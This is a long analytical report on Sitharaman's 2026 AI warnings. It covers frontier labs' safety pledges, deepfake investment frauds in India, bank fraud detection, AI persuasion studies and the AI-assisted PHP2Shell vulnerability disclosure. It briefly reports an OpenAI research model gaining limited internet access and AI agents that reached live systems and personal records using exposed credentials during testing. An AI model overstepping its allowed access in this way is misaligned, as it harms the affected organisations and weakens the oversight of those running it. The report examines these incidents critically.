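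Sitharaman's question still has a fairly clear answer. Even if Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high and the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is over eight million lives, since more than eight billion people are alive. That calculation should not carry much weight alone, because multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can justify alarm about almost anything. But there have also been real incidents, and the person responsible for alignment has admitted that he has no plan. Together, these justify a close examination, though not yet the "temporary ban on improving model capabilities" that Coxon suggested might be necessary.

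### The laboratories' answers since September

Sitharaman had also asked who would demonstrate that safeguards were keeping pace. The day after her speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and a day later he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He was responding to the uproar in America, not to her. Paddo compares the essay with Coxon's posts and finds that the two men agree about the danger but not the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his company would choose its own pace while outside evaluators watched. The essay is a public statement that readers can hold him to, but it provides very little evidence about safeguards.

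Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), was more specific. He asked for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Governments would be able to block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a rule aimed at the self-improvement loop. Such laws would let people outside the company check its claims, which is necessary to answer Sitharaman's question. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. The charge is reasonable, since big companies can pay for compliance more easily than small ones, but it is an objection to how a law is written, not to outside testing itself.

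In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The delay is a sacrifice for the company, and he said no incident had forced it. But smaller-scale research continues, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Outsiders also cannot easily see what a company's chips are doing, so for now they mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the delay.

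OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An independent inspector could test the second claim by timing a halt. The system differs slightly from the circuit breakers Sitharaman wanted in finance, because somebody first has to notice the problem and give the order.

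OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are probably the closest yet to the demonstration she asked for. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have written them for decades, and a nuclear regulator can reject the argument and keep the plant shut. But OpenAI set its own requirement and could relax it under pressure from a competitor. Its safety cases will reassure the public only to the extent that independent experts can read them, see the evidence and refuse to approve them.

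On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's documented decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision weakens Anthropic's September reply to Coxon, in which the company cited a policy on when to slow down. A policy that a company can rewrite alone reassures people only while they trust the company. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to develop faster. A group this broad is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the number of signatures does not show that its models are unsafe.

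Sitharaman's third question was about a "structured collective effort". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company backed Amodei's September call, which was a form of collective agreement. But none of these announcements created a body with shared rules, inspectors and the power to stop a member that breaks the rules.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

According to Nolan, in September Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in its stock market listing, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Most of that wealth would go to founders, employees and investors. Users also benefit, including Indian banks that use such models to catch fraud. But a farmer in Bihar who owns no AI shares and never uses a chatbot would be just as exposed to a rogue superintelligence as Amodei.

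The laboratories' leaders are risking their own lives along with everyone else's, unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of the pollution. Sitharaman's complaint still holds, because they chose that risk and the farmer did not. But selfishness does not fully explain their behaviour. If each company believes that a more reckless rival would build the same system anyway, it will see stopping alone as giving up the reward without removing the danger. Her phrase about the distribution of risk describes the unfairness well but leaves out this problem, which a single company cannot solve by being more conscientious.

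Society also cannot rely on making the companies pay afterwards. A court cannot collect more than a company owns, and no court would exist after an extinction, so any shift of the burden has to come before the harm. Both companies will have to disclose serious risks in their prospectuses when they list their shares, but a prospectus protects investors, who can decide not to buy. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause model development until a regulator has set rules and to ban superintelligence permanently. This would put nearly all the burden on the developers, but it would also delay useful models that may be harmless. Amodei's November proposals would let development continue but give outsiders the power to test a model and governments the power to block it.

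All these measures depend on American law, but India's banks have some leverage as customers. They could refuse to buy a model until its maker lets an independent evaluator test it and publish the results.

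## Deepfakes and payment fraud in India

At the Fest in October 2025, eleven months before she called AI a double-edged sword, Sitharaman said she had seen several deepfake videos of herself. NewsDrum's *FM Sitharaman asks fintechs to strengthen risk management to check AI misuse* (2025) reports that she concluded new frauds work by "hacking trust" rather than by breaching firewalls. Much of a bank's security is meant to keep strangers out of an account, but in the frauds that use her face, the account holder logs in, enters the correct PIN and sends the money.

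### The fake endorsements

Sitharaman did not say which videos she had seen, but fact-checkers had already found several that fit her description. Sharon's *Fact Check* (2025) exposed one on 30 June 2025 in which Sitharaman seemed to endorse an investment platform. Storyboard18's *Deepfake Danger* (2025) reported that the Press Information Bureau's fact-checking unit flagged several more circulating on Facebook in August. One promised ₹10 lakh (₹1 million) a month in return for ₹22,000.

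Fake videos of Nirmala Sitharaman promoting investment schemes continued to circulate in 2026. News On AIR carried official denials on 7 January (*Govt debunks fake video claiming FM Nirmala Sitharaman promoted investment scheme*, 2026), 30 March and 9 June. In July, the scheme on offer promised ₹2.5 lakh a month for ₹22,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Did Nirmala Sitharaman promote a scheme promising ₹2.5 lakh monthly?* (2026). On 22 August, three weeks before her 2026 speech, News On AIR reported a promise of ₹5.5 lakh a week for the same amount.

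The promised return varies widely but the entry price hardly changes, which suggests that the criminals copy one another or reuse a script. The price is low enough for a retired teacher to risk. The official denials reach people who follow government fact-checks, but not necessarily the people the video advertisements target.

In a case involving fake videos of another public figure, police arrested four men linked to a digital marketing company, NDTV reported. Officials said the men had sold Chinese cybercriminals access to their Facebook advertising accounts, which the buyers used to promote the videos. On 19 October 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, warned of a variation on this fraud. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) describes Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which Modi, Sitharaman and state chief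 ministers appear to offer welfare payments.

### One fraud, from the video to the bank accounts

PioneerEdge's *Noida-based duo arrested in Rs 65 lakh cyber fraud case in Dehradun* gives the police account of a fraud in northern India. A Dehradun man looking for investments online found a Facebook page with a video of Sitharaman advertising a return of ₹6.5 lakh (₹650,000) on ₹21,000 in seven days. He registered through a link on the page, and people claiming to represent the company contacted him. Between 7 and 29 May 2025, they persuaded him to transfer ₹66.21 lakh (₹6.6 million) to several bank accounts, then stopped answering.

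Police arrested two men from Noida, near Delhi, and said they had links to criminals abroad. The men had a fake company, NG Traders, and 18 to 20 current accounts across India. Businesses use current accounts for frequent payments, so large sums from strangers attract less notice there than in a personal savings account. Police also seized two company seals, five card machines and 14 QR scanners. BrokersView's *Fake Finance Minister Endorsement in Deepfake Video* (2025) calls the video a deepfake and says the men were sentenced to jail, but the police account mentions only arrests.

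PioneerEdge does not say where the money went after those accounts. ThePrint reported that investigators in a different investment fraud traced a payment to a mule account, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. The gang withdrew the cash from several ATMs and later bought cryptocurrency with it. The same account had made more than 50 other suspicious transfers. Each transfer gives the police another bank to contact. Banks can no longer freeze the money once it has become cash or cryptocurrency.

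The fraud often continues after the first payment. A 76-year-old man in Belagavi, Karnataka, invested a small amount after watching a YouTube video of Sitharaman, and an app soon showed a profit of $65,000. When he tried to withdraw it, the fraudsters demanded ₹4.2 lakh in "customs duty", which he paid. He realised it was a fraud only when they asked for another ₹2 lakh, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Video Of Nirmala Sitharaman Used To Dupe A Man*. A doctor in Hyderabad, also 76, lost ₹86.44 lakh in a similar way after clicking on an advertisement in her name. He paid for registration, trading charges, taxes and fictitious approvals from SEBI, the securities regulator, according to the Telugu daily Andhra Jyothy (2026).

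AI's part in the Dehradun fraud seems to have been small but important. The fake video got the victim's attention and trust. The rest of the scheme, as police describe it, relied on people who talked to him for three weeks and a supply of bank accounts. Fraudsters had both long before deepfakes existed. Better video may bring in more victims, and a chatbot could play Priya's role in thousands of conversations at once. Sitharaman's claim that AI helps fraud spread faster is therefore plausible, but a single case cannot show how many deepfake victims a doctored photograph would also have fooled.

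### What the official figures count

The broadest official count comes from complaints to the Home Ministry's cybercrime portal and its 1930 helpline. Millennium Post gives the yearly totals up to 2025, and the Malayalam daily Madhyamam (2026) published a six-month figure in mid-July. The averages in the last column are one total divided by the other.

| Period | Complaints | Amount reported | Average per complaint |
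|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 262,000 | ₹551 crore | ₹21,000 |
| 2022 | 694,000 | ₹2,290 crore | ₹33,000 |
| 2023 | 1.31 million | ₹7,465 crore | ₹57,000 |
| 2024 | 1.92 million | ₹22,848 crore | ₹119,000 |
| 2025 | 2.40 million | ₹22,495 crore | ₹94,000 |
| Six months to mid-2026 | 1.27 million | ₹10,178 crore | ₹80,000 |

Neither these figures nor the other official statistics below isolate AI's role, so nobody can use them to work out how much money Indians lose to deepfakes.

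Reported losses tripled in 2024 and then levelled off, although tools for faking video and voices kept improving. This fits poorly with the idea that better AI keeps raising losses. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's losses will be about ₹20,400 crore, roughly a tenth below 2025. These figures don't show that AI is harmless, because banks and police may have become quicker at blocking money, which would hide a rise in attempts, and the number of complaints is still growing. The steep rise before 2024 is also hard to interpret, since more victims probably learned where to complain.

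ThePrint's *Cybercrime saw 24% spike in 2025* (2026) attributes 76 per cent of the 2025 losses, or roughly ₹17,100 crore, to investment frauds, and 9 per cent to "digital arrests". Fake Sitharaman videos promote investment frauds of this type. But the category also includes Ponzi schemes and fake share tips that involve no deepfakes, so losses to fake investment videos were at most about ₹17,100 crore and could be far lower.

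Older people lose much more on average. The news agency ANI reported in *Cyber Fraud* (2026) that 103,488 senior citizens complained of losing ₹4,005 crore in 2025. That is about ₹3.9 lakh each, four times the average for all complaints.

Police and bank statistics are even less useful for identifying fraud that uses AI. The National Crime Records Bureau sorts registered cyber frauds into categories such as online banking, cards, ATMs and fraudulent calls, but the list in The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026) has no category for AI or deepfakes. The bureau also does not record how much money victims lost. In 2025, police opened 55,484 formal investigations, compared with 2.8 million reported cybercrimes, or about 2 per cent, according to ThePrint.

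Banks reported 293,239 cases of card and internet fraud in the financial year 2023–24 but 5,997 in 2025–26, and the amount involved fell from ₹2,061 crore to ₹36 crore, according to the parliamentary reply in TaxGuru's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026). The reply does not explain the fall. A 98 per cent drop in two years, while citizens were reporting more fraud than ever, more likely reflects a change in what banks report than a change in crime.

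In that reply, Sitharaman's ministry also said that the RBI keeps no record of the amounts frozen, recovered and refunded to victims. She wanted safeguards to develop as quickly as the risks, but without a count of AI-assisted fraud or of refunds, her ministry cannot tell whether they do. A modest first step would be to ask on the complaint form whether the victim had seen a video or heard the voice of somebody famous. The answers would be imperfect because victims do not recognise good deepfakes, but investigators could check a sample.

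### How banks look for fraud

A machine learning model for fraud detection learns from past payments that investigators have marked as legitimate or fraudulent. It finds combinations of features that are more common in fraud, such as a large night-time transfer to an unknown account, and uses them to score each new payment. The bank sets a threshold, and payments that score above it trigger an alert or a refusal. NPCI supplies all banks with such a system for UPI, which can both raise alerts and refuse payments, according to a minister's reply reported in IANS's *Govt Bolsters Fintech Ecosystem with New Regulatory Frameworks* (2026). The reply does not include figures for how many frauds the system catches or how many legitimate payments it stops.

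This approach has trouble with hacked trust. The Dehradun victim was using his own account and wanted to pay. His payments may have been unusually large, but legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat, can be too.

The receiving account is often easier to recognise. A mule account may lie idle for months, then receive money from a dozen strangers and be emptied within the hour. The RBI's innovation arm built an AI tool called MuleHunter to search for such accounts, using 19 patterns of behaviour it had identified with banks. MuleHunter could in principle have flagged the NG Traders accounts without any information about the video or the victim. In its reply, the ministry lists MuleHunter among the measures against fraud but gives no results for it. The ministry also mentions a new company, the Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation, which is supposed to use AI to detect fraud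 across digital payments in real time.

Most of the reported results come from simpler tools. Banks and the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre share a Suspect Registry, a common blacklist that needs no AI. By March 2026, the registry had given its members details of more than 2.7 million mule accounts and led them to decline ₹9,518 crore of transactions, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). The figure measures refused payments, and a criminal whose payment fails may try another account. Still, the list is valuable because when one bank updates it, all the others can use the new information immediately.

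Acting quickly after a complaint has also saved a lot of money. When a victim calls 1930, the system alerts the banks the money passed through, and they can freeze whatever is left. It had saved ₹11,158 crore by 30 June 2026, according to NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud* (2026). Ranjan (2026), in *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*, compares a similar sum with more than ₹55,000 crore of scams. Adding the first half of 2026 brings the reported total of scams to about ₹66,000 crore, so the system has saved roughly a sixth. The Dehradun victim complained only after the fraudsters had gone silent, which gave them at least three weeks to move his first payment.

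### 24.7 million alerts

Even a very accurate model produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. The following example starts from the real number of UPI payments in August 2026, 24,509 million. The three rates are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and neither NPCI nor the RBI reported them:

- One payment in 100,000 is fraudulent.
- The model flags 90 per cent of fraudulent payments.
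- It also flags 0.1 per cent of honest payments.

| | Payments in the month | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 245,090 | 220,581 |
| Honest | about 24,508.8 million | about 24,508,755 |
| Total | 24,509 million | about 24.7 million |

Only about 0.9 per cent of the alerts are real frauds. The model flags 111 legitimate payments for each fraud it catches, even though it correctly clears 999 of every 1,000 legitimate payments. It also misses about 24,500 frauds.

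The assumed fraud rate is probably the right order of magnitude. Citizens filed about 200,000 complaints a month in 2025, close to the 245,090 frauds in the example. The comparison is rough because those complaints cover more than UPI, one complaint can involve many payments, and some victims never complain.

If a bank employee spent five minutes on each alert, the month's alerts would take about 2.1 million hours, or the full-time work of nearly 13,000 people. India's banks could hire that many, but reviewers who see 111 false alarms for every fraud would soon learn to click "approve" on everything, and their checks would stop preventing fraud. About nine alerts would also arrive every second, for payments that normally finish within seconds.

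Sitharaman's demand for human oversight therefore can't sensibly mean that a person must check every alert. Banks could let software ask the customer a question in most cases and have employees review those involving large payments, older customers or recipients with several warning signs. A better model would also help. If it flagged only 0.01 per cent of honest payments and still caught 90 per cent of frauds, the alerts would fall to about 2.7 million, and 8 per cent of them would be actual frauds. Raising the alert threshold would not achieve this, because the model would miss more frauds.

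A person who gets involved can detect things the model cannot. In November 2026, an elderly couple in Vadakara, in Kerala's Kozhikode district, lost ₹3 lakh after seeing an AI-generated video of Sitharaman. Manorama News (2026) reported that they might have lost more if bank officials had not stepped in. An employee can ask who the money is for, and anyone who has heard about the fake videos will recognise the scam from the answer.

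### Slowing a payment down

In February 2026 Malhotra announced an RBI discussion paper on "lagged credits", meaning payments that reach the recipient after a delay, and on extra confirmation for groups such as senior citizens. The paper, published in April, proposed holding certain transfers of more than ₹10,000 for an hour, during which the sender could cancel. It also proposed letting older customers and people with disabilities have a trusted person confirm transfers above ₹50,000.

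Most people would rarely notice a one-hour delay on payments above ₹10,000, since the average UPI payment is about an eighth of that amount. The delay would help someone who panics during a "digital arrest" and realises it was a scam after the call ends. It would also give banks time to examine the recipient's account and have staff review the riskiest alerts. But it would hold up some large, urgent payments that are legitimate, such as a deposit that a hospital wants before an operation.

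A one-hour delay on payments is far too short to stop an investment fraud. Senjo (2026) reported in *Senior citizen loses Rs 1.41 cr in fake online trading scheme* that a 63-year-old man in Kozhikode district saw a fake video of Sitharaman on Facebook and sent fraudsters ₹1.41 crore (₹14.1 million) in 30 transfers between June 2025 and November 2026. His transfers averaged ₹4.7 lakh, so a delay with a ₹10,000 threshold would have applied to most of the money, but he believed in the scheme for 17 months. A trusted relative who had to approve the payments might have stopped him much sooner.

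That relative would also have to recognise the fraud, and could be the person stealing the money. Older customers may resent asking a son or daughter for permission to spend their savings, so the arrangement should probably remain their choice. Banks would also have to offer it to younger customers to protect people like the 45-year-old woman in the same district who, according to the Hindi daily Punjab Kesari (2026), lost ₹49.2 lakh to another fake video.

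The anti-fraud measures that the Finance Ministry listed for Parliament in August do not include a payment delay. Of the ideas for stopping these frauds, the delay comes closest to the circuit breakers Sitharaman asked for a month later, because it would be automatic.

### Opinion and elections

Sitharaman's warning about elections concerns another way of exploiting trust. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt et al., 2025) reports three experiments that measured AI's effect directly, with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

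A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions by roughly 8 or 9 points, about 40 per cent more than reading a short message written by the same model. More than a third of the effect remained a month later. Combining the most effective methods raised the average shift to almost 16 points. These are large effects for a few minutes of text, and newer models may well be more persuasive.

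The experiments give little support to her reported worry about using models at a "micro" level. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the arguments added less than a point on average. Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign could therefore do considerable damage by telling everyone the same confident falsehoods.

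Attitudes to actual candidates can be harder to move. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The American shifts were smaller probably because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

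A shift of 3.9 points on a scale of support does not mean that 3.9 per cent of voters switched sides. Participants had also agreed to read what the model wrote, whereas most people in a real campaign would ignore it or close the window. Taking this into account, Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by conventional campaigning. They judged conventional methods easier to expand to large numbers of people, but better ways of getting people to talk to a political chatbot could change that quickly.

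All three studies used text. None tested whether a deepfake of a candidate, like the fake videos of Sitharaman, changes votes.

Real-world covert campaigns have had mixed success. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who was behind it. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

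OpenAI's account is evidence that supporters of foreign governments use AI to try to influence politics and sometimes find an audience. It does not measure how many readers changed their minds or how they voted. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so a campaign that used a downloadable model would not appear in its report.

A chatbot can persuade voters without changing who wins an election. Suppose a million people vote in a constituency, 5 per cent of them have a long conversation with a partisan chatbot, and 3 per cent of those switch from one leading candidate to the other. Those 1,500 switched votes would change the margin by 3,000, enough to decide a very close race but not most others. The effect would be smaller if the other side ran a chatbot too. Experiments strongly support Sitharaman's warning as reported in Prabhasakshi, that AI can influence public opinion.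 According to Mathrubhumi's headline, AI could change the result of an election. This is possible in a close contest, but neither the experiments nor OpenAI's report contains a case where it happened.

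## AI in cyberattacks and in the defence of banks

Sitharaman said attackers could use AI to automate "larger, more sophisticated cyber attacks", but that technology can also help repair the weaknesses it creates. A good test of both claims came on 21 October 2026, forty days after her speech, when website operators around the world rushed to install emergency fixes for PHP, a programming language for building and running websites. Security researchers working with AI models had shown that two flaws in PHP, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on someone else's server.

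PHP runs on 69.3 per cent of the websites whose language the survey firm W3Techs could identify, according to EconoTimes' *India Urges PHP Users to Patch Two Critical Remote-Code Flaws* (2026). A bank can depend on PHP without knowing it. Don Smith of the security company Sophos points out in Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026) that PHP can sit beneath hosting platforms and products that a firm buys from others. A bank whose payment software is written in another language may still run its complaints page on PHP, and an intruder who controls that page could use it to try to reach something more valuable.

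### Two years of suspicion, twelve days of work

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, and a developer fixing one of the reported problems noticed that the language could mishandle memory in a way that might help an attacker. Developers could imagine an attack but found no concrete way to carry one out, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). They drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many add-ons. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, now calls the delay "a structural failure".

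Calif, another security firm, began its own audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) says Calif's researchers worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported the same underlying fault on 11 August, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August.

AI helped to prove that the memory fault was dangerous, but a developer had seen signs of it two years earlier, so the headline of *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly right to credit AI with finding both flaws. The proof may matter more than the discovery. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the 2024 bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Banks routinely postpone repairs in the same way, since they know of far more weaknesses than they can fix and start with the ones attackers can use. If AI can turn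 a theoretical weakness into a practical one in twelve days, a bank's postponed repairs are riskier than they were when managers approved the delay.

Earlier in the year, the Foundation had also helped to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws. The Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not that scan, with making the full danger clear. A bank should therefore be wary of assuming its software is safe on the basis of one scan by one powerful model.

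### The leak

Pearlman writes that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The two flaws were in how PHP handles memory and errors, which nearly every visit to a PHP website involves, so a careless fix could have broken a large part of the web. A small group worked on the fix in secret for ten weeks.

At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Early posts rated the flaws 10 out of 10 for severity, but the true score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. The next morning the software company Chainguard released copies of PHP that already contained the fix, which anyone could identify by comparing them with the old version. The PHP team moved its release up to 14:00 UTC on 21 October and published at 13:40, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s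 Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

Details of the flaws may have got out before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came three days before the leak. Someone may have disclosed the flaws, someone else may have found one independently, or the attempt may have been a researcher's test. The known dates support OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, but attackers may have found them soon afterwards.

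Many operators did not wait for the fix. Governments in Europe shut down websites and the FBI issued an urgent advisory, as Business Today's *'Critical vulnerabilities'* (2026) reported. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' websites, had received advance warning and put protections in place, Business Today's *AI uncovers critical PHP security flaws* (2026) reported. AI had helped to find the flaws, but people who knew about them let the information out two days early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) attributes the scramble to the leak and the broken embargo.

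### How much harm followed

Popular AI (2026) warns in the newsletter *PHP2Shell* that the widespread website downtime was a precaution and not evidence of a break-in. A website looks much the same whether its owner has switched it off or hackers have knocked it out.

Evidence of break-ins came later and was patchy. On 22 October, Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Flaw* (2026) reported no known Indian victims. The next day, EconoTimes reported that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had identified code demonstrating an attack, but this does not show that anyone had used it to break in. On 28 October, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) gave the most specific count, 24 compromised firewalls. It also reported targets in four countries and linked the attackers to China.

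Whittaker concluded on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks. By 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) described the flaws as "widely exploited". CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, had also described widespread exploitation but published no count. Threat researchers at Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million installations that might be vulnerable, so 24 firewalls is a tiny number by comparison. It is also a minimum, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months.

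Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the emergency was real or "mass hysteria". Low recorded damage cannot settle the question, because it could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was smaller than people feared. It would be more informative to compare break-in rates at sites that installed the fix on the first day with rates at similar sites that waited a week.

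The October fix also left a gap, which the PHP team closed in November along with six other critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). A bank that had installed the October fix had to patch again four weeks later.

### Why a fix starts a race

A published fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the weakness. A skilled person once needed time to develop a usable attack from that comparison, but AI can now do much of this development.

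In July 2026, the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, that let strangers take control of websites. The search took about ten hours and cost $25 in computing. The flaw was the first of its kind in WordPress's core in almost a decade. Demonstrations of the attack circulated within hours of the fix, and real attacks began in less than two days.

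The $25 covers the computing but not the wages of the people who set up the search. It is also the cost of one successful search, and a company that sells security services has reason to publicise its most striking result. Even if only one such search in a thousand succeeded, each flaw would cost $25,000 in computing, which a criminal gang could afford.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| PHP: first signs of the memory fault to a working attack | About two years |
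| PHP: start of Calif's audit to its report | 12 days |
| PHP: Calif's report to the published fix | 71 days |
| PHP: leak of the identification numbers to the published fix | Under 23 hours |
| WordPress: published fix to real attacks | Under two days |

Repairing PHP took about six times as long as Calif's audit took to produce a working attack. AI helps the PHP team check reports and group those with the same cause, but people still make every decision and work on every fix. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. Sitharaman asked for this kind of human responsibility, and it has become a bottleneck for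 the team.

Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable doubts that AI has made serious flaws more common. He told Business Standard that AI is "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles", though he considered the PHP flaws serious. The PHP team's figures fit his view. Still, the team is small and has to sort through all the findings to identify the serious ones.

Once a fix exists, a bank must find every copy of the faulty software, try the fix on a test system and then install it in stages. It cannot safely skip the test, because a fix that stops salaries from going out may do more immediate harm than the original flaw, which may never be attacked. Criminals have no customers to protect, so they can try an unreliable attack at once.

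In an example with invented figures, attackers need 40 hours after the release of a software fix to produce a working attack. A large bank takes 6 hours to find its copies of the affected software, 18 to test the fix and 12 to install it, finishing 4 hours before the attack is ready. A small bank waits 72 hours for its software supplier and takes another 24 to install the update, so it is exposed for 56 hours. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 12 hours, the large bank is exposed for 24 hours and the small one for 84. A bank that installed fixes fast enough last year may therefore be too slow now.

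AI could also shorten the bank's tests, but it does little to help a bank that is waiting for a supplier. While it waits, the bank can put a filter in front of the vulnerable system to block suspicious requests, as Srinivas L of the Indian firm 63SATS Cybertech recommended, or switch the system off.

### India's defences

CERT-In told Indian organisations on the night of 21 October to install the fixes and published separate guidance for small businesses the next day. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said the agency had alerted operators at 60,000 vulnerable sites, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes noted that CERT-In's public notices did not include this number. Banks reviewed their applications, prepared alternative routes for traffic and took some non-critical services offline, according to an Economic Times report, cited by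 EconoTimes, that did not name the banks or the services. Razorpay, a payments company, advised its merchants and developed AI-assisted tools to detect flaws.

The central government also planned a high-level review. A senior official told Business Standard that the preparedness of Indian enterprises was "very weak", especially among small and medium-sized firms. Some stored login details in plain text, and most had never changed their systems' default passwords. Attackers can guess such passwords without a frontier model, so for these firms AI mostly makes it easier to try the same simple attacks on thousands of businesses.

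In October CERT-In disclosed that developers of frontier models had told it their AI agents had accidentally reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents had read business records, including personal data, using credentials that the organisations had left exposed.

CERT-In has also published an undated "blueprint" for defending against AI-assisted exploitation of flaws. Its title refers to digital infrastructure in general and doesn't mention banks or a particular model. A CERT-In advisory of 20 November 2026 gives stronger evidence for the part of Sitharaman's claim about attacks than the PHP break-ins, which do not show whether the intruders used AI. The agency had found attackers in India using AI agents to look for exposed systems, steal credentials and quickly adapt known attacks, partly by analysing software updates. It listed companies,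 technology providers, government bodies and universities among the targets.

The advisory also describes thefts in which intruders changed business records or approvals, so that a legitimate payment system sent money to the wrong recipient. CERT-In treats these thefts separately and does not attribute them to AI. They affected technology firms outside the financial sector, including some that support government-linked payments. On 11 November, Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026) reported that banks were tightening checks on how their fintech partners sign up merchants and pay out money.

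### Which banks gain

The case for defenders is based on the period before 20 October, when PHP's developers cooperated with them, several firms searched for flaws, and they had ten weeks to prepare. One repair could then protect millions of websites, and Cloudflare could protect many customers at once. An attacker who finds a flaw has to keep it secret and use it against one target after another.

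From 21 October the advantage shifted towards attackers, because every operator had to install the fix and an attacker needed to find only one that had not. Sites on PHP 8.1 or older had to upgrade PHP first, which can mean rewriting parts of the site. AI is therefore probably most useful to defenders while a flaw is still secret, and to attackers once the fix is public.

A large bank can benefit from the first period and survive the second. It has staff on duty at night, may get early warning from its suppliers and can reroute traffic. But it also runs more software than a smaller bank, including forgotten old systems, and holds enough money to make a long attack worthwhile.

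India's regional rural banks, which lend mainly to farmers and small businesses in the countryside, are more likely to fit the pessimistic view. The official's remarks about weak preparedness concerned small firms in general, so they are only indirect evidence about these banks. Each regional rural bank has a larger sponsor bank. If the sponsor or a shared supplier installs fixes for it, the small bank gets much of the large bank's protection. Otherwise, it faces the same automated attacks with far fewer people. Taking services offline is also a worse option for a bank whose customers have no other branch nearby.

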